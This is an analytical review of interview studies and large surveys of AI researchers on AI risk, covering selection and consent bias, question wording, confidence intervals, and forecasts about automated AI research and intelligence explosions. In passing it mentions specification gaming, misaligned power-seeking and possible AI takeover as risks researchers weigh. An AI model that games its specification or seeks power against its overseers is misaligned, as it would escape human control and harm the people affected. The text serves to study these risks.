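All three had doubts about the evidence. Krakovna considered it strong for specification gaming, which had more than 70 known examples, but weaker for goal misgeneralisation and quite uncertain for power-seeking. She estimated that her concern rested about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on real examples, though she said she was partly making the numbers up. Hilton thought there was a strong case that AI will become very powerful, but a much less certain case that it will be misaligned. These are opinions about the evidence in 2023, and researchers have since studied far more capable systems.

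The anonymous researcher agreed with critics that the evidence was weaker than governments usually expect before adopting expensive policies. The researcher gave three reasons for being convinced anyway: a good record of judging probabilities, the poor quality of the counterarguments, and the many accomplished people in the community who believed in the danger. The last reason means that opinions within the community are not fully independent, which was also a problem with Kruel's series. McLean had tried to prevent this by asking for participants' own reasoning, but four of the 17 thought people in AI safety did not think for themselves enough. One added that many probably defer to others without realising it.

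### Permission to publish

In July 2024, AI Impacts still said on its page that it was waiting for permission to publish more summaries. The researchers whose summaries are missing may have refused, needed an employer's approval or not replied.

Consent to publish selects participants a second time, after they have already chosen whether to be interviewed. The two effects multiply:

published odds = odds in the field × ratio of acceptance rates × ratio of consent rates

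If a field is split evenly between people who find the evidence strong and people who find it weak, but the second group is half as likely to accept an interview, the interviews will divide two to one. If those in the second group who are interviewed are also half as likely to allow publication, the published interviews will divide four to one, and 80% of the experts in them will call the evidence strong.

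Nobody outside the project can tell which way consent affected these results. A researcher might withhold an alarming forecast to avoid embarrassing an employer, or withhold doubts to avoid annoying colleagues. However, if AI Impacts had published only named interviews, readers would not know about the 25% estimate of the probability of extinction, since the two named researchers gave about 10% or less.

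A count that includes every interview is not affected by who consented to publication. Gates calculated percentages from all 97 interviews, although the *AI Risk Discussions* website contains only 83 transcripts. Hadshar's statement that "most" interviewees found the evidence for misaligned power-seeking at least somewhat speculative or uncertain also covers all six interviews. "Most" therefore means at least four people, but readers can check only three interviews. The other three may include one or two people who found the evidence convincing, and their reasons would have been especially useful.

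*Big Picture AI Safety teaser*, an early announcement of McLean's study, said that transcripts would probably follow. The final report instead consists of summaries and selected quotations. Many participants commented on drafts, so they could correct mistakes but also soften what they had said.

### Asking only people who are already concerned

There are good reasons to interview only people who work on AI safety. Hadshar had too few resources for a representative sample and wanted people who knew the evidence. Many AI researchers don't know it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of 111 AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the incentives argument that Gates presented.

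Interviews with insiders can also uncover disagreements that outsiders would miss. A survey might record that McLean's participants all took existential risk seriously, but they worried about very different dangers. Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at EleutherAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and was more worried about permanent extreme inequality, at around 5%. Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social rules would destroy people's trust in banks and courts. Turner thought an AI might take over if a human told it to, but not because it had misunderstood its instructions. These experts would probably want different government policies.

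Participants are often most informative when they concede points against their own side. AI Impacts points out that people who work on AI risk have an incentive to see the evidence as strong, so their admissions that it is weak deserve more weight than their expressions of confidence. This applies less to the anonymous researcher, who cared little about what current systems could do, because someone who relies mainly on theory can easily admit that there are few real examples.

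But neither study can show how many AI researchers share the community's basic assumption. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of researchers named an existential threat from AI as their greatest worry. Even complete agreement among McLean's participants would be weak evidence that the danger is real, because people who find the arguments unconvincing seldom choose a career in AI safety, and some of those who later change their minds leave the field.

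According to AI Impacts' *New report*, Hadshar also wanted to see reviews of the evidence against AI risk. Interviews with people who know the arguments for AI risk well and reject them would help with this. AI Impacts tried something similar in 2019, when it interviewed several thinkers about whether AI might be safe by default. Its *Arguments for AI risk* lists among them the economist Robin Hanson and Gleave, who later took part in McLean's study.

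## Twenty-five researchers on AI that automates AI research

AI companies increasingly use AI to develop AI. If a system became good enough at this work to build a better version of itself, that version could build a better one still, and so on. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and a very fast form of it an "intelligence explosion". Severin Field, who had surveyed AI experts about existential risk for a 2025 paper, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 about whether and how this might happen. Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger published the results in March 2026.

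McLean and Hadshar interviewed only people who already worked on AI safety. Field and colleagues also interviewed researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several universities, and looked for people who disagreed with the rest. Even so, 20 of their 25 interviewees considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

### Two smaller studies from 2024

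In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each on behalf of the research group Epoch AI. Three worked at large industry labs or had recently left one, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one worked at a start-up.

Owen first asked the eight researchers how they spent their time. They described choosing a hypothesis as crucial but quick, while coding and debugging took up much of a project. All eight expected automation over the next five years to focus on this engineering work. Two thought that within five years AI agents would be able to turn a plain description into a working experiment, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two others expected only modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four fell in between.

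In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025), Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to assume that automation had already happened. In the scenario, each employee has 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much mental labour. Most thought progress would speed up far less than 900-fold, because experiments would still need scarce computing power and time to run.

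Leibowich and colleagues summarise the five researchers' estimates as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. The 20 comes from one researcher, who expected 60 years of progress in three. None of the other four gave an overall estimate above ten, and one of them expected three years of progress to take two, a speed-up of 1.5, which is below the published range. Leibowich and colleagues found all five through their professional networks and think the group best represents researchers who expect fast progress.

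### Who took part

Field's team invited 182 people and interviewed 25, a response rate of 14%. They found seven of the 25 by searching the literature, eight through workshops, and ten through their own networks and recommendations. The response rate is higher than Gates's, but Field's team chose whom to invite instead of drawing names at random.

Nine participants were academics, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profit organisations. People with experience of frontier companies made up 11 of the 25, a far larger share than at a typical machine learning conference. This suits a study of what happens inside those companies, but the percentage of participants who held a given view reflects the mix of employers that Field's team ended up with.

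The literature search used terms such as "intelligence explosion". A search like this finds people who have written about the idea, including some critics, but misses researchers who have never thought about it or consider it too silly to discuss in print. One participant, a PhD student, doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem. If that is right, the search favoured an unusual minority.

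At the end of each interview, Field asked participants to recommend researchers who might have different perspectives or had thought deeply about the topic. Asking for different perspectives helps to offset participants' tendency to recommend like-minded people, but asking for people who have thought deeply about intelligence explosions favours those who take the idea seriously.

### Questions that could shape the answers

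The interviews had 14 core questions. The fourth was whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and improves itself faster than people can follow. Field described the scenario to anyone who had not read it. Later questions covered whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, what risks they saw, and how worried they were about these risks compared with other AI risks.

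Participants had therefore discussed a detailed scenario in which automated research gets out of control before they rated their worry. This may have made the danger seem more vivid or more likely. It may also have put some people off, because a scenario with specific dates is easy to criticize. Field could have measured the effect by asking a random half of the participants about their worries before discussing the scenario.

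A question about risks influenced the answers more clearly. It asked whether automated research might create risks or significantly amplify other risks. Field and colleagues report that the most common concern, raised in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify other risks. Because the question suggested this answer, the count can't show how many participants would have raised it unprompted, though some surely would have.

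Field also invited doubt. After asking whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, the interviewer asked whether they were sceptical of parts of the idea. The interviewer also asked whether ways to reduce the risks could do more harm than good. Sixteen transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth, and the wording of the questions may have affected this number too.

### What the researchers expected

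Seventeen participants described roughly the same path. Coding tools first make human researchers faster. AI systems then take over parts of the research while people set the direction, and finally run whole projects by themselves.

Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. The PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out those few in advance. The student added that AI models tend to learn what is typical in their training data, while this skill depends on recognising exceptions. Owen's eight participants, interviewed a year earlier, had also expected engineering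 to be automated first.

The other common obstacle was computing power, which came up in 11 interviews. Five participants mentioned a lack of good data.

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an essay about the interviews, reports that 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Sixteen of the 25 interviewees expressed doubts about explosive growth, so at least three people held both views. The two views are consistent, because AI could replace human researchers without each improvement making the next one come faster.

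Participants were split on "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from AI companies or governments. A former company researcher called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Several participants pointed out that a threshold that is easy to check, such as a particular benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger, while one that describes the danger, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is almost impossible to measure. Others thought that verification would be extremely difficult, or that a threshold set too early would block useful research and one set too late would achieve nothing.

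Many of the doubters wanted AI companies to report more about their work, but accounts of how widely participants supported transparency differ. According to the paper's results section, five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. According to the abstract, almost all favoured transparency-based measures. In the essay, Field writes that interviewees "universally agreed" on making AI developments more visible to the government and the public. All three statements could be true, since a person can favour transparency without preferring it to fixed thresholds. However, only the first gives a count, and most readers will see the stronger statements instead.

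### How far "20 of 25" reaches

Twenty out of 25 is 80%. Suppose that the 25 were a random sample of a large population of AI researchers. The 95% confidence interval then contains every population share p for which a sample result of 80% would be reasonably unsurprising:

|0.80 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 25)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's percentage and the true one. If 61% of the population held the view, the standard error would be about 9.8 percentage points. A sample showing 80% would then be 19 points, or 1.96 standard errors, too high, which is the most the method allows. If 91% held the view, the standard error would be 5.7 points, and 80% would be 1.96 standard errors too low. The interval therefore runs from about 61% to 91%. For Owen's two optimists out of eight, the same method gives 7% to 59%.

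This calculation accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that everyone in the population had an equal chance of taking part, which they did not, and that participants' answers were independent. The answers may not have been independent, because participants generally said that their colleagues held similar views, and many were recruited through networks and recommendations. If the 25 interviews contained only as much information as 12 independent ones, the interval would widen to between 52% and 94%.

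A different calculation deals with the people who did not take part. It makes no assumption about the opinions of the other 157 people whom Field's team invited. If none of them shared the view, 20 of the 182 would hold it. If all of them did, the number would be 177:

lowest share = 20 / 182 = 11%

highest share = (20 + 157) / 182 = 97%

These are called worst-case bounds. They assume only that the 20 participants really held the view and the other five did not. They apply only to the 182 people invited, not to the thousands of researchers the team never contacted.

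The bounds are 86 points apart because 86% of the people invited did not take part. More interviews would narrow the gap only if a larger share of those invited accepted. If the team had invited 1,820 people and interviewed 250, with 200 of them worried, the random-sample interval would shrink to 75–84%, but the worst-case bounds would still be 11% and 97%.

Neither extreme is believable. For most of the 182 to share the view, at least 72 of the 157 who did not take part (46%) would have to hold it, which is quite possible but far from certain. People who find the subject far-fetched have little reason to spend an hour discussing it. If those who did not take part held the view half as often as participants did, 45% of the 182 would hold it, just short of a majority. But some worried company researchers may have declined because of confidentiality agreements.

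A one-question email to the people who had declined would have narrowed the gap between the bounds from 86 points to 42 if 80 of them had answered.

There is also some doubt about what the 20 people said. Field asked how worried they were about automated AI research compared with other AI risks, but did not ask them to rank a list. The figures show each participant in one of three groups: "minimal concern", "serious risk" or "primary AI risk". If the 20 include everyone in the last two groups, some of them may have called the risk serious without placing it among the most urgent.

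### Why companies and universities disagreed

Most of the company researchers thought gradual improvements would lead to automated AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Every interviewee at a frontier company reported regular discussions of recursive self-improvement at work, often encouraged by their superiors, while academics said the subject seldom came up.

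Field lists three explanations that participants gave:

- **Self-selection.** People who believe in the technology are more likely to leave universities for AI companies, which also offer high salaries and large research budgets.
- **Experience.** Company researchers have watched their own systems exceed expectations again and again.
- **Hype.** AI companies depend on investors and have reasons to exaggerate what their systems will do.

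The interviews also suggest that university culture encourages scepticism. Academics remember decades of failed promises about AI, and reviewers reward criticism. According to one participant, an academic who mentions an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some academics may therefore be less sceptical than they sound, though anonymity should have made it easier for them to speak freely.

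If experience explains the gap between company researchers and academics, company researchers know something that academics don't, and their forecasts deserve more weight. If self-selection explains it, company researchers held these views before they saw any internal evidence, so their agreement adds little. The best way to find out would be to interview the same people before and after they move from a university to a company. Views that already differed from those of other academics before the move would support self-selection, while views that changed afterwards would support experience.

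The four former company researchers had seen progress from the inside but no longer had the same reason to promote their former employers, and their views were mixed. This is weak evidence that hype or loyalty explains part of the gap. But people with doubts may also be more likely to leave, and four people are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The gap could be partly due to chance. Suppose that five of six company researchers and three of seven academics see a clear path. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still arise about 18% of the time. The reports of workplace discussions are better evidence, because participants know firsthand what their colleagues talk about.

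Views also varied within each group. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one company researcher thought that progress would be gradual and objected to treating self-improvement as a single event. The study's remarks on other countries are even less certain, because they rest on second-hand evidence from a handful of people. A professor from China said that people there consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and a few Europeans described similar scepticism.

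Prominent academics have also taken up the subject since the interviews. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was co-written by university researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their involvement doesn't show what most academics think, but it does show that the topic is no longer discussed only within AI companies.

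### One human coder and a language model

Field developed the codes alone, so nobody measured whether a second person would have labelled the transcripts the same way. For the figures, the team used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help sort participants by position. According to an example of the instructions, Claude had to find every relevant passage, copy out quotations, choose a position and note whether the participant stated it directly or only implied it. The quotations are a sensible safeguard because a person can check the label against them.

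But the instructions also included the kind of organisation each participant worked for. The language model may well have learned that company researchers tend to expect rapid progress and academics tend to doubt it. If so, it could have labelled unclear answers to fit that pattern and exaggerated the divide shown in the figures. Human coders such as Gates's taggers can make the same mistake, but it is easy to test for with a language model. Field could rerun the same transcripts with the employer removed, or with a false one, and count how many labels change.

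Language models can agree with human coders fairly well. Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, tested two OpenAI models on physics education transcripts that people had already coded. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was above 0.6 for three themes, and agreement on another theme was moderate. Borse and colleagues got these results after adjusting the instructions and settings, which requires human labels to compare with. Field's study had one human coder and reports no such comparison.

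Even high agreement would not prove that the labels were right, as Braun and Clarke argue about human coders. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) extends this argument to language models and uses blind checks by experts instead of treating human consensus as the truth. A few such checks would have suited Field's study, since an expert could read all 25 transcripts in full.

Outsiders can reanalyse Gates's 83 published transcripts, but they probably can't do the same with Field's interviews now. Field told participants that even the anonymised transcripts would be deleted once the research was complete, although participants could ask to have theirs published. Deleting the transcripts protects people who talk about their employers.

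The figures also leave out people whose position was unclear. The numbers of participants in each figure show who is missing:

| Subject of the figure | Academics | Frontier companies | Formerly at frontier companies | Other industry | Non-profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of concern | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| Path to automated research | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 22 |
| Public or internal use | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
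| Red lines | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 19 |

Academics are missing from the table most often. On red lines, four of the nine are missing, compared with one of the seven company researchers. Academics who had thought little about the subject may have given vaguer answers, in which case the figures for academics mainly reflect those with firm opinions. The table's second row adds up to 22 people, but Field's essay gives 21 as the number who clearly addressed the question.

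### Seventeen or ten

The abstract and the results section differ more on secrecy. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants (68%) expected AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for use inside companies or governments. In the results section, ten of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company.

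Missing answers can't explain the gap by themselves. Even if all five people with unclear positions expected secrecy, the total would be only 15.

The abstract's count probably includes some of the mixed answers. One participant predicted that companies would keep their best model and sell a weaker version trained on its outputs. This answer could count as mixed in the figure, because the public gets the weaker version, and as internal use in the abstract, because the strongest model stays inside the company. Adding all six mixed answers to the ten brings the total to 16, and one unclear answer would make 17.

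The wording supports this explanation, because "increasingly reserved" is a weaker claim than "kept internal", and the abstract includes governments as well as companies. Someone who expects companies to release models later than they do now could agree with the abstract without expecting them to stop releasing models.

The two numbers may also come from different coders. Field could have counted 17 while reading the transcripts, whereas Claude helped produce the ten. The 17 could also be a mistake, since 17 participants described the common path to automation and 17 transcripts mention society failing to keep up with AI.

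Without a list of the 17, readers can't tell which explanation is right. The safest summary is that at least ten participants expected companies to keep their most capable research models to themselves, and only four clearly expected public release. Twelve transcripts mention protecting a lead over competitors as a reason to withhold models, and ten mention that computing power used for customers can't be used for research. Ten also mention the main pressure to release models, which is that companies need revenue to satisfy investors.

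### Milestones since reached

Field asked participants what evidence would show that AI was starting to speed up AI research rapidly. Many named something an outsider could observe, so these answers can be checked in a way that most forecasts from interviews cannot.

Several participants mentioned the "time horizon", a measure from the non-profit evaluation group METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out just as the interviews began, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. One company researcher was waiting for a 40-hour horizon and guessed that this would take about five more doublings. At four months per doubling, models would reach it in spring 2027.

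AI reached this milestone several months early. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update shows recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, completing tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from GPT-5's level to 40 hours takes 4.1 doublings, or about 15 months.

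The exact figure is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people need for each task hardly affects the doubling time but could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a horizon measured at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The tasks are also tidier than most research, with clear instructions and results that a computer can usually check.

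Another participant, at a non-profit, wanted proof that an AI system could train a model almost entirely by itself, even if unreliably. Field points to an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an AI agent changes the code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change and starts again. Field also lists success at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a milestone passed since the interviews. But one participant had already cited it during an interview, so it is not evidence that a prediction came true.

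AI has made less progress on the milestone that the sceptics cared about most. A researcher at a large technology company said they would take an intelligence explosion more seriously once models got better at judging research ideas in fields they had not been trained on. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is exactly what the researcher asked for, but both results fit the distinction that 15 participants drew between having good ideas and carrying them out.

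The participant from the non-profit also wanted someone to measure directly how much AI speeds up research inside frontier companies. METR did so at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with employees and compared them with internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

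In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace of progress, mainly because of AI. The non-profit researcher gave a higher threshold, a tenfold boost to AI researchers, but that measures how much AI helps researchers rather than how fast the field progresses. In the scenario that Leibowich and colleagues described, even 900 times as much labour made progress only 2 to 20 times faster, so the boost to researchers may be much larger than the increase in the pace of progress.

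METR's method also goes further than Field's, because METR's staff could check what employees said against company records. Outsiders can't repeat that check. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Protecting a lead over competitors was also the reason Field's participants gave most often for expecting companies to keep their best models to themselves.

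## Three large surveys of AI researchers

An interviewer needs about an hour for each participant, while a web questionnaire can reach thousands of researchers in a few weeks. AI Impacts has run the best-known series of such surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it two years later.

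If those 2,778 people were a random sample of the field, a percentage based on all of them would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. For Field's 25 interviews, the margin was closer to 20. But a large sample doesn't correct for people who decline to take part, or for questions that push answers in one direction.

### How AI Impacts invited researchers

Grace and colleagues started with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The list includes students who co-wrote a single paper, but not company engineers who never publish.

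The team first tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, a generous sum for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. It also sent at least four reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to give people with strong opinions about risk less reason to take part.

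After 1,607 emails bounced, 18,459 people could have responded, and 15% did. That response rate is at least three times Gates's usual rate and about the same as Field's, so worst-case bounds like those calculated for Field's interviews would be about as wide here, despite the much larger sample.

### Did the people who answered differ from the rest?

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

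The team then found that most of these characteristics were not related to participants' answers. For example, participants in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% for the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI. Inviting more people from industry would not have changed that result much if those who declined thought like those who accepted. Region mattered more. Participants who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years sooner than the others.

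These checks are better than anything in the interview studies, but they can detect only bias related to characteristics the team measured. Two professors of the same age and with equal citation counts can disagree completely about AI risk. Suppose researchers who saw a high risk were twice as likely to respond as those who did not. A view held by 38% of participants would then be held by only about 23% of the people invited, and a comparison of job types and citation counts might show nothing unusual.

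The vague invitation made this kind of selection harder but not impossible, because the emails linked to earlier surveys and included some of the researchers' names and affiliations. Many recipients probably knew the series already. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

Grace and colleagues also asked participants how much they had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said "a great deal", which they take as evidence that enthusiasts and activists did not dominate the sample. But according to the appendix, 1,113 participants, about 40%, said either "a lot" or "a great deal". Nobody knows the equivalent figure for people who did not respond, so it is impossible to tell from either number whether interested researchers were overrepresented.

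It would matter if they were, because on the questions about extinction, people who had thought more about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little.

Another comparison in the appendix shows a far larger difference, but it looks like a mistake. In it, 71% of the 1,113 gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of more than 10%, as did 34% of the 621 who had thought little. That would be about 1,000 people, but only about 1,030 in the whole survey gave such an outcome even a 10% chance. So almost none of the other 970 or so participants could have done so, which is hard to believe. The appendix also gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which would be impossible if 71% of the same group had answered above 10%.

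The payment test is another check for bias. If the paid and unpaid groups gave similar answers even though more of the paid group responded, that would suggest reluctant researchers think much like willing ones. But with about 1,000 people invited in each group, only a fairly large difference would show up.

### All tasks by 2047, all jobs by 2116

Grace and colleagues asked when human-level AI would arrive in two ways. Some participants estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, by the same standard of quality and cost. Both questions were about what would be possible, not whether employers would replace workers.

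| | Answers analysed | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Yet the forecast date for every job is 69 years later than the date for every task.

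Grace and colleagues don't know why, but point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so participants asked about jobs may have allowed for wars or other disasters. The job question also came after participants had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about specific, difficult jobs first probably leads people to give later dates than they would if they considered "every task" in the abstract.

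The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the participants gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, by 2040, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years, by 2057.

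The team assigned people to the two versions at random, so differences between the participants can't plausibly explain such a large gap. The published date of 2047 combines the answers to both versions. If the team had used only one version, the date would have been seven years earlier or ten years later.

The way the team combined the answers also needs some explanation. From each participant's three answers, it estimated a curve showing how the probability of HLMI rises over time. It then averaged the curves:

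F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that participant i gives to HLMI arriving by year t, and n is the number of participants. The year 2047 is when the average F(t) reaches 50%, not when the typical participant sees an even chance of HLMI. For example, if a tenth of participants thought HLMI would never come, the other nine-tenths would have to average about 56% for the overall average to reach 50%.

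Individual forecasts varied enormously around this average. The published graph shows a narrow band around it, but Grace and colleagues warn that the band is narrow because the sample is large, not because researchers agreed.

Wording effects matter less when researchers compare answers to the same questions over time. The 50% date for HLMI was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. Both used the same mix of wordings, so a real change in opinion is the most likely explanation.

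The forecasts moved by 13 years in little more than one year, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think three years later. In 2023, participants thought there was at least a 50% chance that AI could fine-tune an open-source language model by itself by 2028. Karpathy's experiment already comes close to that.

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote that the results were "coming soon", but they do not seem to have appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives newer forecasts, based on questions asked in April and May 2026. The institute questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters every month. This population differs from the one AI Impacts surveys, so a difference between the panel's dates and those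 from the 2023 survey would not show how much AI researchers have changed their minds.

### The chance of extinction

All participants in the 2023 survey divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each then answered one of three more direct questions about extinction. The last column shows how many participants gave the outcome at least a 10% chance:

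| Outcome | Participants | At least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad effect in the long run | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

Between 38% and 51% of participants, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" at one point, but that can't be right for the third question. If 51% had answered above 10%, the median would also be above 10%, and they report that every median was 5% or 10%. The difference matters because many people choose exactly 10%, a round number.

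More participants gave at least a 10% chance to extinction from losing control of AI, the subject of the third question, than to extinction from AI advances in general. This result is also strange, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The gap of four points is small enough to be chance, but a specific story about losing control may also make disaster easier to imagine.

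Three of the four questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future. Some people, such as the anonymous company researcher whom AI Impacts interviewed in 2023, give these two outcomes very different probabilities. The survey results therefore can't show how many participants expected humans to die out.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw examples of the odds of unlikely events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may have thought about the subject before, but nobody has tested how much this reduces the effect.

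In January 2024, newspapers mostly reported that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. That figure was the median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome, and participants disagreed widely. The mean was 9%. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

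Scientific American also reports criticism of the survey's framing and of its authors' ties to groups concerned about existential risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, funded the survey. This is a good reason to read the questions closely, which anyone can do because the team published the full questionnaire and anonymised data. Some of the criticism applies less to the paper than to the headlines about it. Grace and colleagues write that participants are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

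### Four thousand authors in the summer of 2024

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) raise a more basic objection, that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They instead asked researchers what they thought of AI's benefits and risks, and took some of the questions from surveys of the British public to compare the two groups.

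The team drew its participants from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before publication. It collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in the categories for artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. It then picked 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors at random. The list is much broader than AI Impacts' and includes people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. It also includes more people outside universities, which is why the team chose arXiv. Still, 77% of participants worked at universities or research organisations. Only 8% worked in China, perhaps partly because the questionnaire was in English.

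O’Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The share who finished was lower, and the team analysed only completed questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. The table compares the two surveys as shares of everyone they tried to contact:

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 20,066 | 99,516 |
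| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (14%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The UCL survey has more participants because it invited five times as many people, not because people were more willing to answer. It offered no payment and sent two reminders. The paper suggests that this is the largest survey of AI researchers ever conducted, which may be true, but more than 95% of those invited are missing from its results, close to the share missing from Gates's interviews.

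### Benefits, harms and the British public

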